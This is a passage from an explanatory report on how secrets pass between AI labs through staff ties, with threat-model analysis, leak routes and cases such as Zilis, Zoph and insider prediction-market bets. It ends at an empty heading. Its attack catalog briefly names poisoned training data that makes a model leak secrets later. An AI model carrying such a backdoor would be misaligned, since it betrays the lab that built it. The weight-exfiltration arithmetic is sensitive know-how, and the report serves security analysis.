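# Insider conflicts of interest and covert information channels between AI labs

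## What AI labs keep secret and how their staff are connected

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for customers, computing power and a limited number of researchers, and each lab's advantage depends partly on information it does not publish. Some of the people who know this information marry or share houses with people at other labs, keep stock in former employers, or interview with competitors while still employed. Secrets can pass from one lab to another through these connections.

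The problem is fairly new to the field. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, for anyone to copy. By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Researchers may now have to keep findings they would once have presented at a conference confidential, even in private conversation.

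### Weights, insights and plans

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A competitor with a copy of the weights behind ChatGPT, and enough chips to run the model, could offer it to its own customers without training it.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether it is in code, in documents or in someone's head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. A rival that had learned this method before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, even without obtaining a working model. Smaller advances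 also count, such as a better way of cleaning training data or a tuning trick that can be described in a few sentences.

A roadmap is a lab's unpublished plan for what it will train or release, when, and with what resources. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) noted in mid-February 2025 that Anthropic had yet to release a reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), although OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek already had. Eleven days later Anthropic announced one. A competitor that knew the date in advance could have timed its own release around it, but the information lost its value once Anthropic made the announcement.

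Much of this material can legally qualify as a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. A technique that everyone in the field already uses has no value as a secret, and a court may decline to protect a valuable technique if the lab did little to keep it secret. The definition also excludes a researcher's general skill, which they can lawfully use in their next job. The line between general skill and a trade secret is often unclear even to the researcher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not recognize that something they know is proprietary.

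### Insiders, conflicts and channels

An insider is anyone with authorized access to a lab's secrets, including employees, directors and contractors. When Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was about to join OpenAI's board, Open Philanthropy (2017) expected him to visit the lab about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. Attending such meetings regularly gives a director a good view of a small company's plans.

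How much an insider can see depends on how the lab restricts access. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described a shared code repository where anyone with access could look up details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain its model weights.

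A tie is a personal, financial or professional connection between an insider at one lab and a competing lab or someone who works there. It becomes a conflict of interest when it gives the insider a reason to act against their duty to their employer, whether or not they do so. A researcher whose spouse would earn a bonus if a rival lab's product succeeded has a conflict of interest even if the couple never discuss work.

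A covert information channel is a route by which secrets pass between labs without the knowledge of the lab that owns them. It can be a copied file, a remark at home or an answer in a job interview, and the person who passes the secret may not realize it. The term is easily confused with "covert channel" in computer security, which means a hidden path between programs or machines that are not supposed to communicate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention ultrasound and radio signals from a computer's memory as ways to extract data from a machine with no network connection. A covert information channel between labs usually runs through people, and tools that monitor network traffic don't detect their conversations.

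### Kinds of tie

A tie can supply a motive (a reason to pass a secret on), an opportunity (a setting in which it can pass), or both.

- Romantic partners and other members of a household: both. A couple's finances and prospects tend to rise and fall together, and at home each can overhear the other's calls and see the other's screen. Spies have long imitated this tie on purpose. The news agency dpa-AFX, in *Presse* (2026), relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had warned its staff about sexual approaches of this kind.
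- Family: chiefly motive, if a sibling or parent has a career or a large shareholding at a rival. Relatives who live apart have fewer chances to pick up details.
- Friends and housemates: chiefly opportunity. Participants in RAND's expert workshop thought that some of the most valuable insights could leak in a casual conversation at a party. Someone who wants to help a friend, or impress one, need not mean any harm.
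- Former colleagues: opportunity again, and of a sharper sort, because they know which question to ask and can make sense of half an answer. Old loyalties may add a motive.
- Shares in a rival or a former employer: motive alone. The shareholder gains if the other company does well, but owning stock does not provide anyone to talk to.
- A board or advisory seat: both. Directors hear about plans early, and a director who also founded or funded a competitor has a use for them.
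- A job negotiation in progress: both, for a few weeks. The candidate wants to impress, the interviewer wants to hear what the candidate has built, and the candidate can still open the current employer's files.

Established companies reportedly use cash packages in the high six and seven figures to attract and keep researchers (Fortune, 2026). In a suit against OpenAI, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to extract confidential information from prospective hires. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, though the charge remains unproven. AsiaOne reported that the engineer had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture.

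Board seats show that a lab may want a connection that also worries it. *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) describes two cases. Reid Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board after co-founding Inflection AI, whose assistant competed with Microsoft's, and Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board while his venture firm held stakes in OpenAI and Mistral AI. Both arrangements were public. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the director leaves the room when the conflict comes up. Nell Minow, a governance specialist, doubted that this could work, because AI now affects every part of a technology company's strategy. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, replied in effect that companies often invite such directors because they know so much about the sector. A lab may likewise want a researcher with friends at every competitor because of what that researcher knows.

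### Why ties are common

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading labs as a tightly connected group of companies that compete for customers but also invest in one another, buy one another's services and hire from the same small pool of researchers. The best current figures on that pool come from the data firm Zeki, which used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan reports that 60% of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to three competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

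In an earlier analysis reported by Fortune (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The equivalent ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire also measured how well each lab retained people it had hired over the previous two years.

| Lab | Hires per departure (Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Nolan) | Two-year retention, 2025 (Fortune) |
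|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | no figure | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

A lab that few people leave still gains ties through the people it hires. At the average growth rates in the table, about half of OpenAI's researchers and engineers, and three in five of Anthropic's, would at any given time have joined within the past year. Some came from universities, but many had worked elsewhere in the industry and still know people there. Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives, who know the roadmap best, and may also miss others because it relies on public information.

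The number of job moves also understates the number of ties between labs. When one member of a ten-person team leaves for a competitor, the other nine all gain a former colleague there. People also follow each other to new employers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers did the same soon afterward. Sometimes a whole founding team shares a former employer. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's leadership. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, by Axios' count. Some people also return to a former employer. Lilian Weng, who had left OpenAI and co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly rejoining OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

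Many AI lab employees also live and work near each other. OpenAI has its main offices in San Francisco, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a head office in the same city. Google and Meta have their headquarters within an hour's drive. People who work in the same specialty, in the same few neighborhoods, meet at the same parties and sometimes rent houses together. California law also makes changing jobs easy, since it generally voids noncompete agreements, which bar departing employees from joining a competitor. Berger told Meyer that many people in Silicon Valley think the spread of knowledge between companies creates great value.

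### Having a tie, hiding it and leaking through it

Any of these three can occur without the others, though people often confuse them because a scandal usually involves all of them at once. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI as part of an arrangement that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its public write-up that Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky remained an OpenAI director until 2021, so for a time an OpenAI director had a close family tie to a new competitor. The tie was public, and neither Open Philanthropy, in its write-up, nor Mathews and Goldman, in their later account, allege that any confidential information passed through it.

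Hiding a tie means keeping it from an employer that has asked about it, which is different from not making it public. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships in August 2017, and its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* cites the privacy of staff and grantees as one reason. Internally, however, Open Philanthropy has asked its grant investigators to report family, romantic partners, close friends, prior employers and sources of financial support wherever these might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Someone who leaves a partner off such a list may be protecting a leak, but could also be embarrassed, unsure whether a three-week-old relationship counts, or afraid of losing an interesting project.

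Someone can leak information through a tie without hiding the tie or meaning any harm. For example, a researcher can tell a spouse too much even when the whole office knows about the marriage. Leaks also happen where no tie exists, as when a stranger at a conference steers a friendly technical conversation toward what the stranger wants to know. Intelligence officers call this elicitation.

The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently treated human routes of this sort as the most pressing threat to algorithmic insights. This was a judgment about what could happen, not a count of how often secrets have left a lab through a marriage, a friendship or a job offer. Not every such leak harms the public, and according to the same study, it is highly contested whether society gains or suffers when broadly useful techniques spread. Nearly all of a lab's staff will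 have some tie to a competitor, but most of those ties will never pass on confidential information. The practical question for a lab is how much risk the hidden ties add and what it can reasonably do about that risk.

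## Working out what a personal tie could carry

The risk from a personal tie depends on what the insider knows and which files they can open. An office manager engaged to a researcher at a rival lab can reveal little about how models are trained, but an engineer who trains them could give away a valuable method over dinner. Before a lab writes rules about relationships, it needs a threat model, which is a list of what it wants to protect, who might want it and how it could get out.

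### Questions to ask about each secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties of algorithmic insights that a lab can use to build such a list. Four affect how hard an insight is to protect, and two affect how much a rival would want it. Phrased as questions, the properties also work reasonably well for weights and roadmaps.

- How large and complicated is it? One person can memorize a tuning trick, but not a training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code.
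- Who has it? Every engineer who needs a technique for daily work could reveal it. The count should include people with indirect access. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may suggest a restricted technique to an employee who has no permission to open the files.
- Where does it sit? The same technique may be in code, in a slide deck for executives and in several researchers' heads.
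- Can outsiders work it out for themselves? Competitors can easily notice that a product reasons step by step and try to build the same thing. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.
- How easily could a rival use it? A method that improves any language model is worth more to a competitor than one that suits a single type of chip.
- How long does it stay valuable? A technique loses its value when something better replaces it, or when a rival discovers it independently.

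One secret often needs several entries, because locking down a code repository doesn't stop a researcher from describing the technique to a friend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer, whose central mechanism is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

### A worked example

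The figures below are for an imaginary lab whose best model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes. A connection of 100 megabits a second carries 12.5 million bytes a second, so sending them would take about 44 hours. A 300-word description of the lab's training method is about 2 kilobytes, a billionth of the size of the weights.

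| Secret | Size | Time to send at 100 megabits a second | Can someone pass it on from memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | No |
| Training code (50,000 lines) | 2 megabytes | Under a second | Only in outline |
| Training method (300 words) | 2 kilobytes | Under a second | Yes, in about two minutes |
| Result of a failed experiment | One sentence | Under a second | Yes |
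| Release date | One line | Under a second | Yes |

The 44 hours can be shortened. Engineers can compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which usually makes it somewhat worse. At half a byte per parameter, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and takes 11 hours to send. A connection a hundred times faster would carry the full 2 terabytes in under half an hour, and a portable drive can hold the whole file. But an insider who wants the weights still needs access to the machines that store them and has to copy them deliberately. A transfer that large also has a fair chance of standing out in the lab's network records.

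Taking training code also requires computer access, but the file is small enough to email, so an alarm triggered only by very large transfers would miss it. An insider could share the method, the failed experiment and the release date without a computer.

The risk from a personal tie depends on the kind of secret. Marriage to a rival's engineer may give someone a reason to steal weights, but it doesn't make the file any easier to copy. If the secret is a method or a date, the relationship also provides an opportunity to pass it on.

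Until it is announced, a model's release date can be valuable to competitors and to people betting on prediction markets. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how long labs use unreleased models internally. OpenAI used GPT-4 for roughly six months before launching it, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues also expect that labs may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because that would help competitors. Staff would then have to keep these models' existence secret for longer.

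### How secrets could get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted their twenty experts to identify the possible routes, using a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, worksheets and follow-up interviews. Ten experts took part in person and ten asynchronously. The experts judged whether attackers of different strengths could carry out each of a series of attack vectors, meaning individual techniques for getting at a secret.

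The study sorts attackers into five classes by strength, from roughly a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with the equivalent of a thousand specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion. Insiders are in the third class, with criminal syndicates and industrial spies, because they have few resources but a great deal of access. The researchers combined experts' yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, compared these with the experts' ratings of possible defenses, and used the gaps to help set five levels of protection.

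The final catalog contains 44 vectors. Thirty-eight come from a framework for protecting model weights that RAND published in 2024. The other six are specific to algorithmic insights:

- elicitation
- risks from former employees
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets later

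The first three matter most for personal ties. Shoulder surfing, for instance, takes no skill when two people work at the same kitchen table.

The experts put human sources first. They also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, since these routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Elicitation means steering a friendly conversation toward a secret, and it works because the target doesn't notice it. The person asking might say something slightly wrong and wait for the expert to correct it. AI researchers are good targets because their field values open discussion and they often meet strangers at poster sessions and dinners where technical questions are normal. Elicitation also happens in online technical forums and chat groups.

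Intelligence services have used seduction to form lasting romantic or sexual relationships because these give them continuing access to a person. The AI field has many social events where a spy could approach a particular researcher without seeming out of place.

Former employees take their knowledge with them whether or not they copy any files. Some may share it to advance their careers, some for ideological reasons and some by accident. Their knowledge gradually goes out of date, so those who left recently are usually the greater risk. A friend who still works at the old lab can update their knowledge.

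The ratings measure feasibility, not frequency, so an expert can rate elicitation as feasible while thinking it rare. Most participants were security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research, which is needed to judge whether a two-minute explanation would let a rival reproduce a method. Readers also cannot check how much higher human sources scored, because the appendix that is supposed to contain the full scores does not include them.

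The study is also hard to apply to personal ties because none of its 44 vectors covers an ordinary friendship or marriage between people at competing labs. Elicitation and seduction both involve someone who sets out to obtain the secret. The study does warn about accidental leaks in casual conversation, but its experts did not separately rate the risk from a known, honest relationship. Their concern about human sources still makes sense for techniques, because a person needs to pass on so little information. It is less convincing for weights, which nobody can pass on in conversation.

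### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. No confirmed theft of a leading lab's weights appears to have come to light between then and early December 2026, though some later incidents are easy to mistake for one.

The most prominent involve distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.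 They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) since 2024. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against some of these companies earlier in the year.

Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without the weights or help from an insider. This gives a rival another way to catch up, which makes some secrets less valuable.

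In October 2026, hackers twice breached Fireworks, a company that provides AI systems and tools to other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data," which is too vague to establish whether they obtained any model weights. Fireworks is also not one of the labs that build the most capable models.

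The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may never notice, and a lab that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Still, the public record does not support the claim that someone has already passed weights to a competitor through a personal tie.

### What a leak is worth to a rival

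A leaked technique takes more work to exploit than stolen weights do. The recipient needs computing power, data and skilled engineers, so a hobbyist who learned how to train a frontier model could do little except sell the information. A competing lab already has all of these, so the same leak is much more useful to it than to most other people.

A rough calculation shows how much time a technique might save. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a method that halves the computing power needed for training equals about eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and one that cuts it by 20% equals about two and a half months. The rate is an average from an earlier period, so these estimates give only a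 sense of scale.

A leaked method also helps a rival only until the rival would have found it anyway. If its own team would have discovered the method three weeks later, the leak saves three weeks, however good the method is. Labs read the same papers and often work on the same problems, so they would probably soon find many of each other's ideas on their own. Other ideas may give a lab an advantage for years. A lab usually can't tell in advance how long an advantage will last, though it can ask whether the idea is an obvious next step from published work.

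It is easy to overlook that the results of failed experiments can be secrets too. In analyzing the workshop discussions, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted knowing what does not work as part of an algorithmic insight. They cite DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the computing cost of the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and trial experiments. They also cite outside analysts, who estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two numbers measure different things, and the hardware can serve many projects, but the final run is clearly only part of the cost of developing a model. A researcher who tells a friend that a promising idea stopped working on larger models may save the friend's employer months of expensive tests.

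### Whether the spread of techniques harms society

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which techniques labs should share, and they expect the answer to vary with the technique and to change as AI develops.

Leaks could intensify the race between developers. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adversaries who steal model weights could erase years of technological advantage and make race dynamics worse. A lab with a year's lead can delay a release for extra safety tests and still be first. If a theft cuts that lead to a month, the same delay may put the lab behind. This argument is strongest for weights and major breakthroughs. A single efficiency trick passed between two American labs would rarely close a year's gap, although a steady flow of them might.

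Leaked roadmaps could have a more direct effect. A lab that learns its competitor will launch in two weeks may shorten its own tests to launch first. But a lab that wrongly believed its competitor was about to launch might feel less pressure to rush after seeing the roadmap.

Misuse is a separate concern. Some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for small teams to apply to models that anyone can download. If such a technique made it easier to develop weapons, its spread would be dangerous even if it didn't affect the race between labs.

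However, wider access to a good technique can lower prices and improve products. A method that makes models better at medical reasoning helps more patients if several companies use it. Wider access also makes it harder for one lab to gain a lead that nobody can challenge, which some people fear more than a close race.

Safety methods are perhaps the best argument for sharing. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and labs later used the approach to make language models follow instructions and behave more as their developers intended. If one lab had kept the method secret, its competitors' models might have been less safe. But the method also made chatbots much more useful, which increased the commercial rewards for building them, so people on both sides of the debate can reasonably cite it.

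ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* also argues for distributing capable models widely, so that more organizations can defend themselves against cyberattacks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese open model for its own defense. An organization can run such a model on its own machines and keep sensitive material in-house. But this argument is about models with public weights, and it doesn't show that secret techniques should pass privately between companies.

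Most of the benefits of sharing depend on publication. Universities, small companies and critics can test a published method, whereas a leaked one may reach only a single competitor that has reason to keep it quiet. Someone can therefore support open research and still object to covert leaks. Leaks of safety methods are the hardest to object to, because even one more lab using them could do some good. A lab can avoid much of that problem by publishing the methods that mainly make models safer, which also leaves its staff with fewer secrets to keep from friends and partners.

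## What happened in the known cases at AI labs

Three cases provide firmer evidence than expert opinion. An OpenAI director had children with the founder of a future competitor. A start-up dismissed one of its founders as he was about to return to OpenAI. An OpenAI employee used company secrets to bet on prediction markets. The last case is the only one in which an employer has said it found someone misusing confidential information, and OpenAI has not disclosed what the information was.

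### Shivon Zilis and OpenAI's board

Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, became an adviser to OpenAI in 2016 and offered to work ten hours a week for free. She met Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-founder and early funder, through OpenAI and later took senior jobs at his companies, including Tesla and Neuralink. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. Most of the public evidence about her ties to Musk comes from his lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

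Zilis was passing information between Musk and OpenAI years before she became a director. In August and September 2017, the founders were arguing over how to pay for computing power. Zilis testified at the trial that she often told Musk and Sam Teller, who worked for Musk, about her conversations with the other founders, Local News Matters reports. She played at least part of this role openly. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes her telling the court that the founders "were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes."

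Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. California Insider's *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* describes the text messages that followed. Zilis asked Musk whether to stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or to start pulling away, and added that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. Musk told her to stay close and friendly, and said he would actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. Zilis continued to give Musk and Teller occasional news of OpenAI. Under cross-examination, she said her role had been to keep Musk and the other founders aligned.

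These messages come closer than anything else in the three cases to a written decision to keep a channel open, but they can be read in more than one way. Musk knew of OpenAI's plan for a for-profit subsidiary and considered investing in it, so OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to keep him informed. He was also planning to hire their staff, and inside information would have helped him do that. The information that reporters describe was about funding, company structure and people. None of the messages they quote mentions a training method or model weights.

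Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited Zilis to join the board in 2020. Late that year Musk offered to be a sperm donor for her, and she had twins in 2021. According to Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, Zilis had signed a confidentiality agreement, and even her father did not know who the twins' father was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Zilis told him about the pregnancy in 2021 but did not say that Musk was the father. She told him and Altman that in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her it was about to publish the story.

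Several directors then wanted Zilis removed, according to Brockman's testimony in a news report that Sarkari Forms reposted. She had described her relationship with Musk as platonic, and a majority of the board voted to keep her. Brockman explained that the directors had relied on her to keep "the Elon conflict under control."

The arrangement lasted about seven more months. In February 2023, according to another report that Sarkari Forms reposted, Zilis texted a friend that she had to resign because Musk's "effort" had become well known. By then, Altman had discovered that Musk was planning a rival venture and recruiting OpenAI's staff. Zilis wrote that there was nothing to be done "when the father of your babies starts a competitive effort." An OpenAI timeline dates the start of xAI, Musk's AI company, to March 2023, a few weeks after she decided to leave.

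OpenAI alleged that Zilis knew about Musk's plans before the public did, while she was still a director. If so, a member of OpenAI's board knew a competitor's roadmap. Telling the rest of the board would have betrayed Musk's confidence, but keeping quiet would have left OpenAI unaware of something it badly needed to know.

The main dispute is about what information, if anything, Zilis passed from OpenAI to Musk between 2020 and 2023. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers used messages to argue that Zilis kept Musk informed of the company's decisions after he left. Gold concluded from the evidence that she was effectively a conduit until Musk started his own company. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk after joining the board, and that their relationship did not affect her conduct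 as a director.

Zilis voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which became one of Musk's main grievances. The vote is evidence of her independence, but a director can vote independently and still disclose too much at home. The "info flowing" exchange took place two years before she joined the board, so it cannot show a breach of a director's duties. None of the messages that Gold, Hinchliffe and Local News Matters quote shows her passing board information to Musk while she was a director.

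When a lawyer asked whether her loyalties were divided, Zilis replied that her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit humanity, so a director there, unlike at most companies, could reasonably see no difference between loyalty to the organization and loyalty to humanity. Her answer is still hard for a reviewer to assess, because a person could sincerely hold this view and also think that humanity gains when a second lab knows what OpenAI is doing.

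#### What the verdict left open

On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors did not rule on OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, in which the company accused Musk of trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

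The jurors also did not have to decide whether Zilis had fulfilled her duties. She was not a defendant, and had originally sued alongside Musk but withdrew at her own request. The jurors could find that Musk had waited too long to sue without deciding who had told him what.

The lawsuit also shaped which evidence came out. OpenAI wanted to prove that Musk had known about its for-profit plans for years, so it had a reason to stress how much of its information had reached him through a well-informed go-between. Internal investigators looking into a suspected leak would have asked different questions, such as which board papers Zilis received and whom she spoke to in the following days.

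A 2018 exchange between Zilis and Musk became public only in October 2025, when a judge unsealed it, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025). OpenAI was still pressing them for more documents at the time. Without the lawsuit, the messages would probably still be private.

#### Where the safeguards were weak

OpenAI's leaders knew that Zilis worked for Musk, and that job was her only relevant tie to him when she passed on the information she admits sharing. A rule about romantic partners or children would not have covered this. In 2018, OpenAI seems to have needed an agreement about what a go-between could tell Musk once he had left the board and begun recruiting its staff.

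By 2021 the problem was concealment, because Zilis had promised secrecy to the person who created the conflict. That promise was incompatible with any duty to inform the board. A company can ask directors when they join, and every year after that, whether they have signed anything that would stop them from reporting a tie.

After July 2022 the board knew about the children and relied on trust. In his quoted testimony, Brockman mentions no list of topics that Zilis would stay out of and nobody assigned to check that she did. The same board handled another conflict more formally. When it considered an energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest, both disclosed the interest and neither voted. But abstaining from a vote on one contract is much simpler than keeping a director away from everything that might interest Musk.

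### Barret Zoph's return to OpenAI

Thinking Machines Lab is an AI start-up run by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. On January 14, 2026, Murati announced that Barret Zoph, a co-founder of the start-up and its chief technology officer, had left. OpenAI, Zoph's former employer, announced the same day that it was hiring him.

The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The Journal's sources said Murati discovered in the summer of 2025 that Zoph was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. Zoph at first denied it, but he and the colleague later confirmed it. He took a break and returned in July to a role with fewer responsibilities. In January he and two others asked that he have more say in decisions, and Murati responded by asking why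 he had not been doing his job. She fired him two days later.

The reasons for the dismissal are disputed. The Information and *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) give further accounts of them.

| Source of the account | Account of the dismissal | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| One unnamed person familiar with a staff meeting | Murati said she had fired Zoph for poor performance and speaking with competitors | The Information |
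| Murati, speaking to staff | She cited "unethical conduct" | Core Memory, cited by Kahn and Goldman |
| Zoph | The company fired him only after learning that he was leaving, and never cited performance or unethical conduct to him | The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Independent |
| Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive | Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and she fired him on Wednesday | Bloomberg, cited by Kahn and Goldman |

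Zoph called any suggestion that the company had given him such reasons "false and defamatory." In a memo to OpenAI's staff, Simo acknowledged the talk of unethical conduct and wrote, "We do not share these concerns."

The reported relationship was between two people at the same company. It had begun when both worked at OpenAI, and the colleague later returned there. The Independent does not say whether the relationship continued after that, so it is unclear whether the two were ever involved while working at competing labs. Nobody has shown that any secret passed through the relationship.

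The phrase "speaking with competitors" comes from a single unnamed source and could describe an ordinary job interview. The stronger claim that Zoph shared confidential information with a competitor is unverified. Each company had a stake in its own version. Murati was losing a co-founder while reportedly seeking money at a $50 billion valuation, and OpenAI was defending someone it had just hired. Neither company has published the findings of an investigation.

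Simo said publicly that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks." If talks with Zoph ran that long, he was negotiating with a competitor while still working at Thinking Machines. For anyone worried about leaks, that would be the most important tie in the case. Such talks are lawful and ordinary, but they give an insider a motive and an opportunity to leak. By Simo's account, Murati learned only two days before she dismissed Zoph that he might leave.

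A rule about office relationships would therefore have missed the main risk. The useful safeguards would have been a way to limit a senior person's access once talks with a competitor become known, and a quick, neutral inquiry before anyone gave staff a reason for the dismissal. The inquiry would have protected Zoph as well as the company. Within two days of his departure, reporters had published an accusation of unethical conduct, and he had no findings to cite in response.

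### Bets on OpenAI's launch dates

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on future events, including when a company will release a product. In early 2026, Simo told OpenAI's staff that the company had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets." Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays the story from Wired. OpenAI said its policies forbid using such information for personal gain, but it did not name the employee or give details of the trades.

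An insider's bet can reveal a lab's roadmap even if no competitor is involved. In a hypothetical example, a contract pays $1 if a lab releases its next model by Friday, and it trades at 20 cents, which means bettors collectively put the chance at about 20%. An engineer at the lab who knows the launch is on Thursday buys 15,000 contracts, pushing the price up to 60 cents. At an average of 40 cents, the contracts cost $6,000. They pay out $15,000 on Thursday, for a profit of $9,000.

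Anyone watching the market, including people at rival labs, sees the price triple. How much that tells them depends on how often prices jump for other reasons. Suppose the price jumps like this in 80% of the weeks when a launch is coming and in 10% of the weeks when it is not. Out of 100 weeks that start with the price at 20 cents, about 20 will bring a launch, and 16 of those will have a jump. Of the 80 weeks without a launch, 8 will have a jump. So two out of three jumps (16 of 24) will come before a launch. If rumors cause jumps in 40% of the weeks without a launch, 32 of those weeks will have a jump, and only one jump in three (16 of 48) will come before a launch.

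Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has described this effect as an attraction, telling Axios in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market." The incentive can lead a lab employee to reveal a launch date publicly by betting on it, without intending to tell anyone or knowing anyone at a competitor.

#### The suspicious trades

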